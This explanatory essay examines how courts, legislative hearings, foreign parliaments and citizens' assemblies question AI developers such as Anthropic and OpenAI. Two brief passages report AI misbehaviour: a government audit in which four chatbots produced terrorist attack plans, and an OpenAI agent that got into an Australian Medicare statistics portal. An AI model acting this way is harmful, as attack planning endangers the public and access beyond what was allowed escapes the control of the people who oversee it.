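In January 2026, after the two sides had settled, a judge unsealed documents in the case, and the *Washington Post* went through more than 4,000 pages. An extract in Price (2026), *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions*, quotes an internal plan for "Project Panama", Anthropic's effort to buy, cut up and scan "all the books in the world". The plan continued, "We don’t want it to be known that we are working on this." Hershberger (2026), *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book*, reported that Anthropic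 estimated the world had about 130 million unique books. Staff discussed approaching the New York Public Library, or a library that was "chronically underfunded".

These documents also show why a document needs a second source, since a plan in a company's files may never have been carried out. They record that the Strand, a New York bookshop, was interested in supplying used books, but when the *Post* asked, the shop said it had never sold Anthropic any. Sridhar told the *Post* that the case had been resolved and again pointed to the court's ruling, according to the Turkish site Harici.

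### What Anthropic had told the public

The court record lets readers check several earlier statements. In 2023 Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that Claude "is trained using data from publicly available information on the Internet", together with non-public datasets it obtained commercially, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Did Anthropic just reveal how it will try to beat Universal's landmark copyright lawsuit*. By then, Anthropic had held millions of pirated books for more than two years. The statement may be literally true, because anyone can download from a pirate library, but few readers would take "publicly available" to include pirated books. Murati used the same phrase about Sora a few months later.

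Whether the sentence was also incomplete depends on which models Anthropic trained on the pirated copies. Alsup wrote that Anthropic had trained various models on parts of all three pirate collections. The spreadsheet that Anthropic took back would have helped outsiders work out which models.

In the same filing, Anthropic (2023) described training as deriving "facts, patterns, relationships, concepts, and other uncopyrightable information" from data. But Alsup concluded from the internal evidence that Anthropic had come to value books like the plaintiffs' most highly, and for their creative expression, because customers wanted Claude to write well. He still found the training lawful, but a policymaker who had only the 2023 filing would have had a poor idea of why the company wanted novels.

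In January 2024 Anthropic told another court, in a case brought by music publishers, that it could not license enough content to train a model like Claude "at any price" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *GenAI tools ‘could not exist’ if firms are made to pay copyright*). The next month it hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to find books. That spring Turvey sent "an email or two" to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had persisted, as another technology company soon did with one publisher. The January claim could still be right, because a few such deals would not have supplied everything a model needs, but from the record Anthropic appears to have hardly tested it.

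Transparency scores can miss all this. Anthropic's 2025 card for its Claude 4 models listed public web data, non-public data from third parties, paid contractors' work, data from users who had opted in, and data the company had generated itself. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave the company the point for disclosing how it acquires data. The passage it relied on doesn't mention millions of scanned books, although "non-public data from third parties" might be meant to include them. Anthropic's description of the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, is at least as broad. It lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, "and other sources". Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 (2026) is more specific about web crawling and dates it from March 2024 to July 2026.

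### The Musk trial

Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, now the company's president, of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Unlike most lawsuits of this kind, his went to trial, in Oakland in spring 2026. Over 11 days the jury heard more than 20 witnesses and saw hundreds of exhibits, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

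The trial let the public watch the people who ran OpenAI, including Altman, Brockman and Musk, answer questions under oath. Lawyers showed emails, diary entries and some embarrassing text messages, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trial revealed more about Altman's removal by the board. Farrow and Marantz had reconstructed the removal the month before, using memos and sources who could stay anonymous. The witnesses in Oakland, by contrast, gave their names, faced cross-examination and risked prosecution if they lied.

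Despite all that evidence, the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding at once and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there had been no finding on the main claim, that he thought the evidence for it was strong, and that he planned to appeal. OpenAI's side called the lawsuit a competitor's "after-the-fact contrivance", according to *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The judge had questioned Musk's motives throughout but thought the trial was worth holding because it brought clarity.

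### Whose questions a lawsuit asks

Musk owned a rival AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman as chief executive, so his lawyers asked about promises, money and control in OpenAI's early years. They had much less reason to ask how the company tests its current models, although many people would have liked to know. Outside the courthouse, demonstrators held signs saying that the real losers were ordinary people whose lives the industry was upending.

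The authors' lawyers in the Anthropic case were also working for their clients, and they established in great detail which books the company had copied and how. Once Anthropic offered about $3,000 a book, the authors had good reason to accept, even though settling meant giving up a trial at which Amodei and Mann might have had to explain the downloads in public. The settlement also left other courts without a binding precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Destroying the pirated files suited the authors, but it will make it harder for anyone else to find out what was in them.

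## Legislative hearings and written questions

Legislators can ask a developer about jobs, elections, children or anything else on which a parliament might pass a law, while the lawyers in the Musk and Anthropic cases had to ask questions relevant to their clients' claims. In the United States, though, each committee member usually gets only a few minutes for questions, and most witnesses attend because they accepted an invitation.

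### How a US hearing works

A committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, sets the subject and date of a hearing and picks most of the witnesses. Executives have good reasons to accept an invitation, since a hearing gives them a say in the law and declining looks bad. They also tend to know what is coming, and some talk with senators beforehand in meetings the public does not hear. In May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Altman and other witnesses about how to regulate AI. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, thanked the witnesses for having also met senators privately. When Altman returned to the Senate two years later, Senator Jacky Rosen thanked him for spending time with her the day before.

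If an executive declines to testify, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. In Senate committees, the chair normally needs the agreement of the other party's senior member or a majority vote, while some House chairs can sign one alone. The minority can't issue one by itself. For a hearing on children's safety online in January 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee had to subpoena the heads of Discord, Snap and X. A witness who defies a subpoena can be prosecuted for contempt of Congress, but only if the chamber votes to refer the case and the Justice Department takes it up.

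Witnesses send in written testimony before the hearing and open with a shorter spoken version. In May 2025, Altman put his aside and told senators about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis.

The Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, but other committees often don't. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of Altman's second appearance, before the Commerce Committee, shows no oath before he began. Knowingly lying to a congressional inquiry is a federal crime with or without an oath. But a prosecutor has to prove that the witness knew the statement was false, so a witness can say "I'm not sure" as safely in a hearing as in an interview.

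Senators then take turns, usually of five minutes each, including answers. Blumenthal allowed seven minutes in 2023. Even so, when Chris Coons asked whether it would be better to train models on a written set of values, Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases models at all, and Coons had to interrupt him with two and a half minutes left. In 2025 Cynthia Lummis ran out of time just after telling Altman she was pleased that he was releasing an open model.

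Senators who run out of time can send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing. The committee prints the answers with the transcript. The company's staff and lawyers can draft them, nobody can interrupt, and a company that replies late or vaguely faces no automatic penalty.

### Altman in 2023 and 2025

Thirteen senators attended the 2023 hearing. Blumenthal said he wanted to hold new technologies accountable and avoid repeating Congress's failure on social media. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and well-known critic of the AI industry.

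Marcus was a useful questioner. Blumenthal had asked Altman for his "biggest nightmare", suggesting that it might be the loss of jobs, and Altman had talked about jobs. Marcus pointed out that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Blumenthal let Altman answer again, and he said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world". This was still vague, but it was a more serious admission than his first.

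The 2025 hearing had no such critic among its witnesses. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, called it "Winning the AI Race", and the four witnesses came from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Many questions were about energy, building permits and competition with China. Some senators also tried to attract investment to their states. John Curtis asked what would make Utah appealing for data centres, and Dan Sullivan promoted Alaska's gas, land and cold weather. Brian Schatz pressed the witnesses on paying people whose work trains AI models, then gave Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, 15 seconds each "for some cheerleading" about better government services.

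#### From licensing to "disastrous"

In 2023 Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether the tools he was building should need a licence. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman answered. John Kennedy then asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman first proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, with tests that a model would have to pass before release, and mandatory independent audits. He told Mazie Hirono that the licensing was meant for future systems, not the models then available.

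In 2025 Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to follow Europe into "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman said, "I think that would be disastrous." He did not call for licensing in his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025).

Cruz invited that answer with his wording, and Altman could say that he had always wanted something lighter than what Cruz described. But requiring a licence or a test before a company can release a model is a form of prior approval. Altman had also changed his emphasis on outside checks. In 2023 he wanted the law to require audits, but when John Hickenlooper asked in 2025 about voluntary evaluations by independent experts, he praised outside testing as part of OpenAI's existing process.

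Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid of rules going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works." He was admitting that he had changed his mind, but his reason was too general to assess. In these questions, neither Cruz nor Schatz reminded him of the agency he had proposed. Either could have asked which event since 2023 had changed his view, and whether he still thought the most capable models should need permission before release.

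Two Democratic members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later wrote to Altman and quoted his 2023 testimony that AI companies should test models internally and externally before release and publish the results.

#### "I have no equity in OpenAI"

Kennedy also asked Altman in 2023 whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and the questioning moved on.

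Altman's answer was specific and given under oath, but it was incomplete. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that he had a tiny indirect stake in OpenAI through an old fund of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, and had once had another through a fund of the investment firm Sequoia. He could defend the 2023 answer on the ground that he owned no shares in his own name. But Kennedy had asked about money, and most listeners would have taken the answer to mean that Altman had no financial stake at all. Kennedy could have drawn out the indirect stakes by asking "Directly or indirectly?" Investors' holdings in private companies are mostly not public, so an outsider would have struggled to discover these stakes without help.

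#### Which answers could outsiders check?

Several of Altman's other answers were specific enough to compare with what happened later.

| Year | What Altman told the Senate | Who could check it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months | At the time, only insiders | OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| 2023 | OpenAI did not have an advertising-based business, though he "wouldn't say never" | Anyone who used ChatGPT | OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 |
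| 2025 | OpenAI would release an open model that summer | Anyone who wanted to download it | OpenAI released open-weight models that August |
| 2025 | OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence during President Trump's time in office | Nobody, without an agreed definition | The term ends in January 2029 |

The promise of an open model is the best of these because it had a deadline and the public could see whether OpenAI kept it. The forecast about artificial general intelligence also has a deadline, but Altman calls AGI "a weakly defined term" in his testimony, so he and his critics could disagree in 2029 about whether the forecast had come true. In the same document, he recalls that Brockman told a Senate hearing in 2016 that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away, a range so wide that almost nothing that happens during a witness's career could contradict it.

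Altman told Josh Hawley and Jon Ossoff, who had raised the danger of systems that compete for people's attention, that OpenAI's business did not depend on adverts. He also told them that OpenAI was so short of chips that it would be happier if people used its products less. The answer about adverts was true at the time, but when Cory Booker later asked about the future, Altman did not promise that it would stay true. By 2025 he was proudly telling senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

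In 2025, Altman gave Tammy Duckworth an answer that deserved a follow-up. He said OpenAI had given a copy of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to only one outside organisation, the US national laboratories. Microsoft was selling access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service at the time, and Smith was also a witness. Duckworth could have asked both men how the two arrangements differed, but she invited the rest of the panel to talk about the laboratories.

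### Spoken answers and written answers

At the 2023 hearing, Altman told Kennedy that OpenAI could send his office a long list of dangerous capabilities to test for. "Can you send me that information?" Kennedy asked. "We will do that," Altman said.

Kennedy followed up with two written questions, one asking for a list of the tests OpenAI used for dangerous capabilities and the other for "a specific list of tests" that a model had to pass before release. Altman replied just over five weeks after the hearing, in *Questions for the Record* (2023). In answer to the first question, he enclosed the GPT-4 System Card and gave the page numbers. The card, a report on the model's risks, was relevant and had been public since OpenAI released GPT-4.

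He did not supply the second list. He said a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, but not models similar to those already released. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as the percentage of outputs in a risky category that a model should refuse. At other times it decided that its understanding of the risks had "converged" on a point it considered safe enough.

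A careful reader could conclude from this answer, evasive as it may seem, that OpenAI had no fixed set of tests that every model had to pass. That is more useful to know than most of what Altman said aloud. It is also hard to reconcile with his advice to Kennedy that the law should require "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed". Senators can follow up on written questions only by writing again, so Kennedy could not press him on this in the same exchange.

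Thom Tillis, who is not listed among the senators present, asked in a written question to what extent OpenAI had kept records of the copyrighted works in its training data. Altman wrote that the company kept records of its development work, and that most of the publicly accessible material came from sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and Wikipedia. He did not say what the records showed about copyrighted works. Knowing that the records existed would still have been useful to a lawyer planning to sue, because a court could order OpenAI to hand them over.

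Other written answers added very little. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked which guardrails or regulations Altman supported. Altman repeated, word for word, his answer to Kennedy's question about what Congress should consider when writing a law. Durbin also reminded Altman of his offer to help work out who should be liable when AI causes harm. Altman replied that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users should share responsibility for the choices each controls, but he didn't say who would pay in any particular case.

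The published record doesn't always show whether witnesses followed up as promised. Marsha Blackburn asked Altman whether he favoured something like SoundExchange, which collects royalties for musicians. He had not heard of it, and she told him to get back to her. He also offered to send her office figures on Jukebox, OpenAI's music generator. The committee printed written questions to Altman from four senators, but Blackburn was not one of them, so the record doesn't show whether she got an answer. Witnesses often offer to "follow up with your office", and any of these answers can go unpublished. In 2025 Ben Ray Luján asked Smith how many Microsoft engineers worked on reducing energy use. Smith didn't know and offered to find out.

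Luján's question was well suited to writing because it asked for a number that few executives know from memory. Spoken questions work better for finding out a witness's position. When Ossoff asked Altman which capabilities should bring a model under a licensing law, Altman said he would rather send a thoughtful reply later. Ossoff told him to give an opinion anyway, and Altman named the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and to help create new biological agents. A senator who wants both a number and an explanation could send the written question two weeks before the hearing and use the five minutes of questioning to ask about the reply.

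### Research on hearings

Committee members have reasons to speak besides getting an answer. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), the political scientist Ju Yeon Park distinguished hearings that gather information from those that members use to send political messages, which she calls grandstanding. She argued that members grandstand more when they have little power over legislation. This is plausible because a senator who can't get a bill passed can still attract news coverage by speaking at a hearing.

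Roll Call's *Why is Congress grandstanding* (2021) explains how Park measured grandstanding. She used AI to label statements in committee transcripts, separating attempts to get information from political theatre, attacks on the other party, praise for one's own, grilling witnesses and taking policy positions. In *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding* (2023), she scored House committee hearings from 1997 to 2016 this way and compared the scores with election results. When members grandstanded more than they had in the previous Congress, their share of the vote tended to rise.

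Comparing members with themselves is a sensible design because it removes fixed differences between members, such as those between a natural performer in a safe seat and a quiet member in a marginal one, but it can't remove the effects of everything else that changes between elections. The study covers the House, whereas Altman appeared before the Senate.

The score measures how a member speaks, not how good the answer is. Graham's questioning of Montgomery in 2023 would probably score high. He cut her off with "Nope, nope, nope" and demanded to know whether there should be an agency to regulate AI. She said she didn't think so, a clear answer that was slightly embarrassing for IBM. Later Booker asked her more gently whether she could imagine a need for a specific, nimble agency, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." Someone who wanted to know IBM's policy would have needed both exchanges and probably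 further questioning.

*Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections* (Lewallen, Park and Theriault, 2024) reports more grandstanding in hearings about problems than in hearings about solutions or how a policy is working. Members of the minority party did more of it, and the researchers suggest that media coverage encourages it. The paper opens with the January 2024 hearing on children's safety, where several technology executives testified. If the pattern holds for AI, a hearing called in the week after a scandal may produce the least information, even though it will attract the most viewers. A later hearing on a draft bill should produce more, because legislators can ask about specific clauses.

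The choice of witnesses also affects what legislators learn. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2022), Ban, Park and You assembled data on 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. They found that different kinds of witness supply different amounts of analytical information, and that party considerations affect whom committees invite. In their book, *Hearings on the Hill*, they argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape the information legislators collect. In the two Altman hearings, a committee that wanted rules for AI invited a critic of the industry, while one that wanted the country to win the AI race invited four companies that hoped to compete in it. This fits their argument, though two hearings can't prove it.

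### Testing the chatbots directly

When legislators can use a product themselves, they can test it rather than rely on what the company tells them. Before the 2023 hearing, Amy Klobuchar's staff asked ChatGPT to write a tweet telling voters in Bloomington, Minnesota, where to go if there were long lines at their polling place. The tweet directed them to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Because the test had shown that ChatGPT could produce election misinformation, Klobuchar could go straight to asking Altman what he would do about it. He mentioned requests that the model refuses, OpenAI's policies, and monitoring to detect people who generate such messages in bulk.

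Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in an audit that ran from December 2025 to October 2026. All four produced plans for a terrorist attack in the United States, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, will chair the Homeland Security Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027. She has promised that one of her first hearings will deal with AI risks.

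The audit gives Hassan a better starting point than Blumenthal had. It includes replies from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which largely said they were continuing to refine their platforms, a claim that is hard to disprove. But the GAO did its testing in the spring, so senators can ask each company what it changed afterwards and when, and whether it will let the investigators repeat the tests. A repeat test would show whether the changes worked, but only the companies have records of how often real users make such requests and how often the companies catch them.

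### When the executives are abroad

Altman and Amodei live in the United States, where Congress can compel them to testify if enough of its members want to. Most other parliaments can only invite them to appear. Committees in those parliaments can usually summon a company's local staff, but those employees may know little about decisions made in San Francisco.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An Australian Senate inquiry, which was already examining how AI and data centres affected communities, water and energy, asked Altman and Amodei to appear in Canberra on 1 October. "This can't all be done behind closed doors," said its chair, Sarah Hanson-Young of the Greens. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither man agreed to come on that date.

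The companies had a reasonable excuse, since the invitations had arrived only late the previous week. A person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had asked for another date, and the company said it would send other executives from the United States and Australia. OpenAI said it could not arrange for its executives to appear in time, but it arranged to fly Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to Sydney five days later to speak to a different committee.

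That committee, drawn from both houses of parliament, had a much broader subject that included jobs, copyright, national security and other risks and opportunities of AI. It had not asked for Altman or Amodei, and it had to report by 30 November. Kwon is a senior executive, and members were free to ask him about the Medicare portal. But Stan's account shows that OpenAI, as a foreign company, could choose the committee, the date and the witness while telling Australians that it was cooperating with their parliament. Hanson-Young's inquiry could have asked for written answers by a fixed date, which would at least have removed the travel problem.

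Canada's House of Commons ethics committee had the same problem in 2019, when it summoned Mark Zuckerberg and he did not attend. Its members could only arrange to have a new summons served if he entered the country.

After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over violent content and had not told the police. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, did the early questioning. He called OpenAI's safety staff to a private meeting in Ottawa and said afterwards that he was disappointed they had brought no substantial new safety measures. Within days OpenAI promised to change its criteria for referring cases to the police.

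The most important facts had come out before Solomon asked anything, but he could press for a change in policy, and as a member of the government he could credibly threaten legislation. Canadian police can also see whether OpenAI keeps its promise, because they receive the referrals.

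## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Unlike senators, who question developers as elected representatives, the members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery. A government or university invites residents at random, asks those it picks what should be done about AI, and usually pays them for a few days' work.

### From the first letter to the official reply

Belgium's 2024 panel followed the usual steps. The foreign ministry held it while Belgium chaired the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. In January the organisers posted 16,200 letters, and 1,170 people volunteered, according to the Belgian presidency's report *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Half the letters went to people in less favourable social and economic circumstances, because such people volunteer less often. A lottery with quotas for region, language,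 age, sex, education and other traits then filled 60 seats.

The members met in Brussels over three weekends. On the first day they watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and wrote down questions, which experts answered the next morning. On the second weekend they split into small groups to discuss subjects they had picked, such as work, health and defence, and questioned the state secretary for digitalisation. On the third, experts commented on the drafts, and the members voted on each of nine messages to the Belgian government and the EU. In May, officials, companies and civil society groups responded at a public ceremony.

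Each member received 320 euros. The organisers also paid for childcare and provided lodging for people who lived far from Brussels. Only three members dropped out. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found higher dropout rates among young people, racial minorities, people with insecure housing and people with the least education. A carefully balanced panel can therefore become unrepresentative when members leave because of a sick child or an extra shift, so many organisers keep alternates in reserve.

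### The arithmetic of the lottery

A plain lottery among volunteers would produce a panel that resembles the volunteers rather than the public, so organisers set quotas. Assos and colleagues give the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin, where 42% of people are Democrats, 42% are Republicans and 16% are undecided. The organiser might require 40 to 44 members from each party and 12 to 20 undecided voters.

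Suppose that 200 people volunteer for 40 seats. Half the population has no degree, but only 50 of the volunteers lack one. A plain lottery would give every volunteer a 20% chance, and the panel would have about ten members without degrees. Reserving 20 seats for people without degrees would make the panel more like the population, but it would give the volunteers unequal chances of selection, 40% for each of the 50 without degrees (20 ÷ 50) and about 13% for each of the other 150 (20 ÷ 150).

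Volunteers' chances of selection are harder to predict with two quotas. Suppose the organiser also wants 20 members under 40, and only five of the volunteers without degrees are that young. Because both quotas are 20, the panel must have as many older graduates as young people without degrees. If it includes two of the five, 18 young graduates fill the other under-40 seats, which leaves two graduate seats for the 100 older graduates.

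| Group | Volunteers | Seats and chance if the panel takes two of the five | Seats and chance if it takes all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, no degree | 5 | 2 seats, 40% | 5 seats, 100% |
| 40 or over, no degree | 45 | 18 seats, 40% | 15 seats, 33% |
| Under 40, degree | 50 | 18 seats, 36% | 15 seats, 30% |
| 40 or over, degree | 100 | 2 seats, 2% | 5 seats, 5% |

Both panels meet the quotas, but the second more than doubles the chance of selection for the people least likely to be chosen. The drawback is that the five young people without degrees are certain to get in, so the lottery doesn't apply to them.

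Real assemblies have more quotas than this, and nobody could work out the chances by hand. Computer scientists, including Bailey Flanigan and Ariel Procaccia, have written algorithms to calculate them. The software finds many panels that meet every quota. It then gives each panel a probability, chosen so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a seat has as high a chance as the quotas allow. It can then raise the next-lowest chance in the same way. The organiser draws one panel at random, using these probabilities.

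### How far 40 people can resemble a population

If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 40 has about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of including nobody from it. With 60 members, the chance falls to about 5%. A quota of two seats removes this risk, but only for traits the organiser thought to count. Organisers seldom set a quota for people who have lost a job to AI, and two members can hardly show the differences within a group.

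A panel's votes are only a rough guide to public opinion. Even if a panel of 40 people were a perfectly random sample and 60% of them backed a proposal, public support could easily be between 45% and 75%. The members have also spent days learning about AI, so their vote can at most indicate what the public would think if it had done the same.

People who will spend two weekends discussing AI are unusual. For an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, the organisers wrote to 7,000 people. Of these, 734 answered a survey, 177 said they were willing and free to attend, and 40 took part, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The lottery chose from those 177 people, who were 2.5% of those invited.

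The organisers' figures for each stage show what the lottery corrected. Of those who answered the survey, 44% had a university-level education, compared with 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly members chosen by lottery. People on the political right, who placed themselves at 8 or more on a scale of 10, made up 11% of those who answered, 7% of the volunteers and 8% of the assembly. Members were also keen voters. A quota could correct that too, but only if enough people who rarely vote volunteered.

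### French-speaking Switzerland, 2025

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in panels chosen by lottery, designed the four-day programme and ran the discussions.

The EPFL AI Center's final report lists four people who addressed the members: Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre; Olga Baranova of CH++, a group that promotes science and technology in Swiss politics; and two members of the national parliament. The report doesn't say the list is complete, but it includes nobody from an AI company. The members questioned the experts after their talks. The report doesn't include their questions, and its findings include no facts about any developer.

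In the survey, only 10% of respondents said they had high trust in technology companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and research institutes. Academics were a natural choice to invite, but universities have their own interests. EPFL helped to build Apertus, a Swiss language model, and in one of its 20 proposals the assembly asks for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL and Apertus among the examples. The members may well have thought this a good use of money, but they could have judged it better if they had also heard from someone who wanted to spend the money on something else.

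Other proposals would create a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. Another would create an independent body to audit whether AI providers and users follow ethical rules. This is the closest the assembly came to holding developers to account, but professionals would do the questioning.

In a questionnaire at the end, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. Members can tell whether a speaker treats them fairly, but noticing that someone is missing from the programme is much harder.

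### Belgium, 2024

Three Microsoft employees were involved in the Belgian panel. One sat on the seven-member committee that oversaw the process. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union lists the other two among the guest speakers and experts consulted in preparation. The list doesn't separate the two roles, so one or both may only have given advice. It includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

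Even a well-informed company witness might not have faced difficult questions. The organisers left out how AI works because they saw the members' expertise as "social and human, not technological". They also asked the panel for a vision of how AI might develop in Europe, and steered it away from recommending what particular bodies should do. With those instructions, members had little reason to ask what a company's safety tests found.

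Petit and Oleart (2026) are more critical, arguing in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the panel built support for existing EU policy that suited large technology companies. They define citizenwashing as creating the illusion that a decision reflects the public's wishes without seriously considering what people say. They attended all three weekends but could follow only the French-speaking small groups.

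They counted more than 40 experts, most of them from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or critical digital rights groups. The suggested reading included books by Microsoft's president and the head of its AI division. When a member pointed out that the talk about defence kept returning to Ukraine but left out Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator interrupted and called on someone else. The organisers were worried about how critical members had been early on, and changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

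What the members wrote doesn't entirely fit the charge that they merely absorbed the official line. They wrote that a few mostly non-European companies, such as OpenAI, had the power to decide AI's direction, and that these monopolies could become a danger to democracy. They also brought up a robot tax. In a statement published by Press Club Brussels (2024), the Belgian presidency admitted that EU policy did not sufficiently cover two of the members' main concerns, the environment and deepfakes.

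The complaint about speakers is harder to dismiss. During the panel, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers cite these changes as evidence that citizens' panels transform attitudes. But no second group heard different speakers, so nobody can tell how much of the change was a response to good information and how much to the people who presented it. The same doubt applies to the Swiss members, who also ended up more favourable to AI.

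The Belgian panel also produced no new facts about any company. Its members seem to have felt the lack of information, as they wrote that citizens know little about what is happening in AI development and that decision makers were responsible for closing the gap. They were also surprised that the Belgian media took so little interest in them. The organisers had invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came.

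### Smaller panels and local questions

The People's Panel on AI met in London in November 2023, during the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit. Connected by Data, a campaign group, recruited 11 people by lottery and took them to the AI Fringe, a series of public talks held alongside the summit. Some speakers came from technology companies, but the fringe's organisers had chosen them, and they were there to address an audience. Panel members could react to what the companies said in public but could not require the companies to say more.

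Tim Davies of Connected by Data later attended the presentation of the Belgian results. In *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024), he noted that many of the nine messages resembled the British panel's findings. The resemblance could mean that ordinary people in different countries want similar things from AI. It could also mean that a general introduction to AI tends to produce general conclusions, such as keeping humans in charge and leaving no one behind.

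In spring 2026, an assembly in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had the narrower task of advising the county on its own use of AI. Local journalism prompted the assembly. KNKX, a public radio station, had reported that some local governments in Washington State were using AI without clear policies, while Cascade PBS (2026), another local broadcaster, credited its own reporting. Over three weekends the members approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, by the think tank New America. New America puts the number of members at 40, but Sanford (2026), in *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, counted 29, perhaps because some had dropped out.

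The county had an advantage over the Swiss and Belgian organisers because its assembly was asking about the county itself. If a member wanted to know which departments used chatbots, the county could ask its own staff. It could not have answered a question about how OpenAI trained its chatbot.

In Ireland, a jury of 24 people considered a similarly specific subject, AI in healthcare, from September to December 2024. IPPOSI, which brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised the jury. The jury made 25 recommendations, including strong regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

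Some events called assemblies don't choose participants by lottery. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh brought together 99 people for a day-long "stakeholder assembly". One of its proposals was to hold a citizens' assembly, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. California opened its consultation to every resident, which lets far more people take part, but the respondents are self-selected. One respondent wanted the state to compel AI companies to "open up their black box", according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The state published the demand, but consultations are not binding.

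### Who has to reply

The Belgian members asked firmly for their work to be followed up. Petit and Oleart write that a foreign ministry official guaranteed at the last session that it would reach the political level. Belgian and European politicians attended the closing ceremony in May, as did technology companies, according to AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BeEU final event* (2024). But the EU's institutions had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, more than two months before the panel first met. The law was therefore largely settled, though the members could still hope to influence later policy.

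No government had asked for the Swiss assembly's advice, so none was obliged to respond. The organiser calls the result "a compass for policymakers" in EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In Washington State, the Snohomish County Council formally recognised its assembly's work in July 2026 (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Members cannot tell from this recognition which of their 35 recommendations the county will adopt.

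A useful official reply states whether the government accepts each recommendation. If it does, the reply says who will carry it out and by when, and if not, it gives the reason. Members and reporters can then check what happened. In 2016, when the Irish parliament set up the assembly that considered abortion, it provided that the government would respond to every recommendation. An Irish parliamentary committee now wants an assembly on AI. It called for one in its first interim report, according to RTÉ, and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

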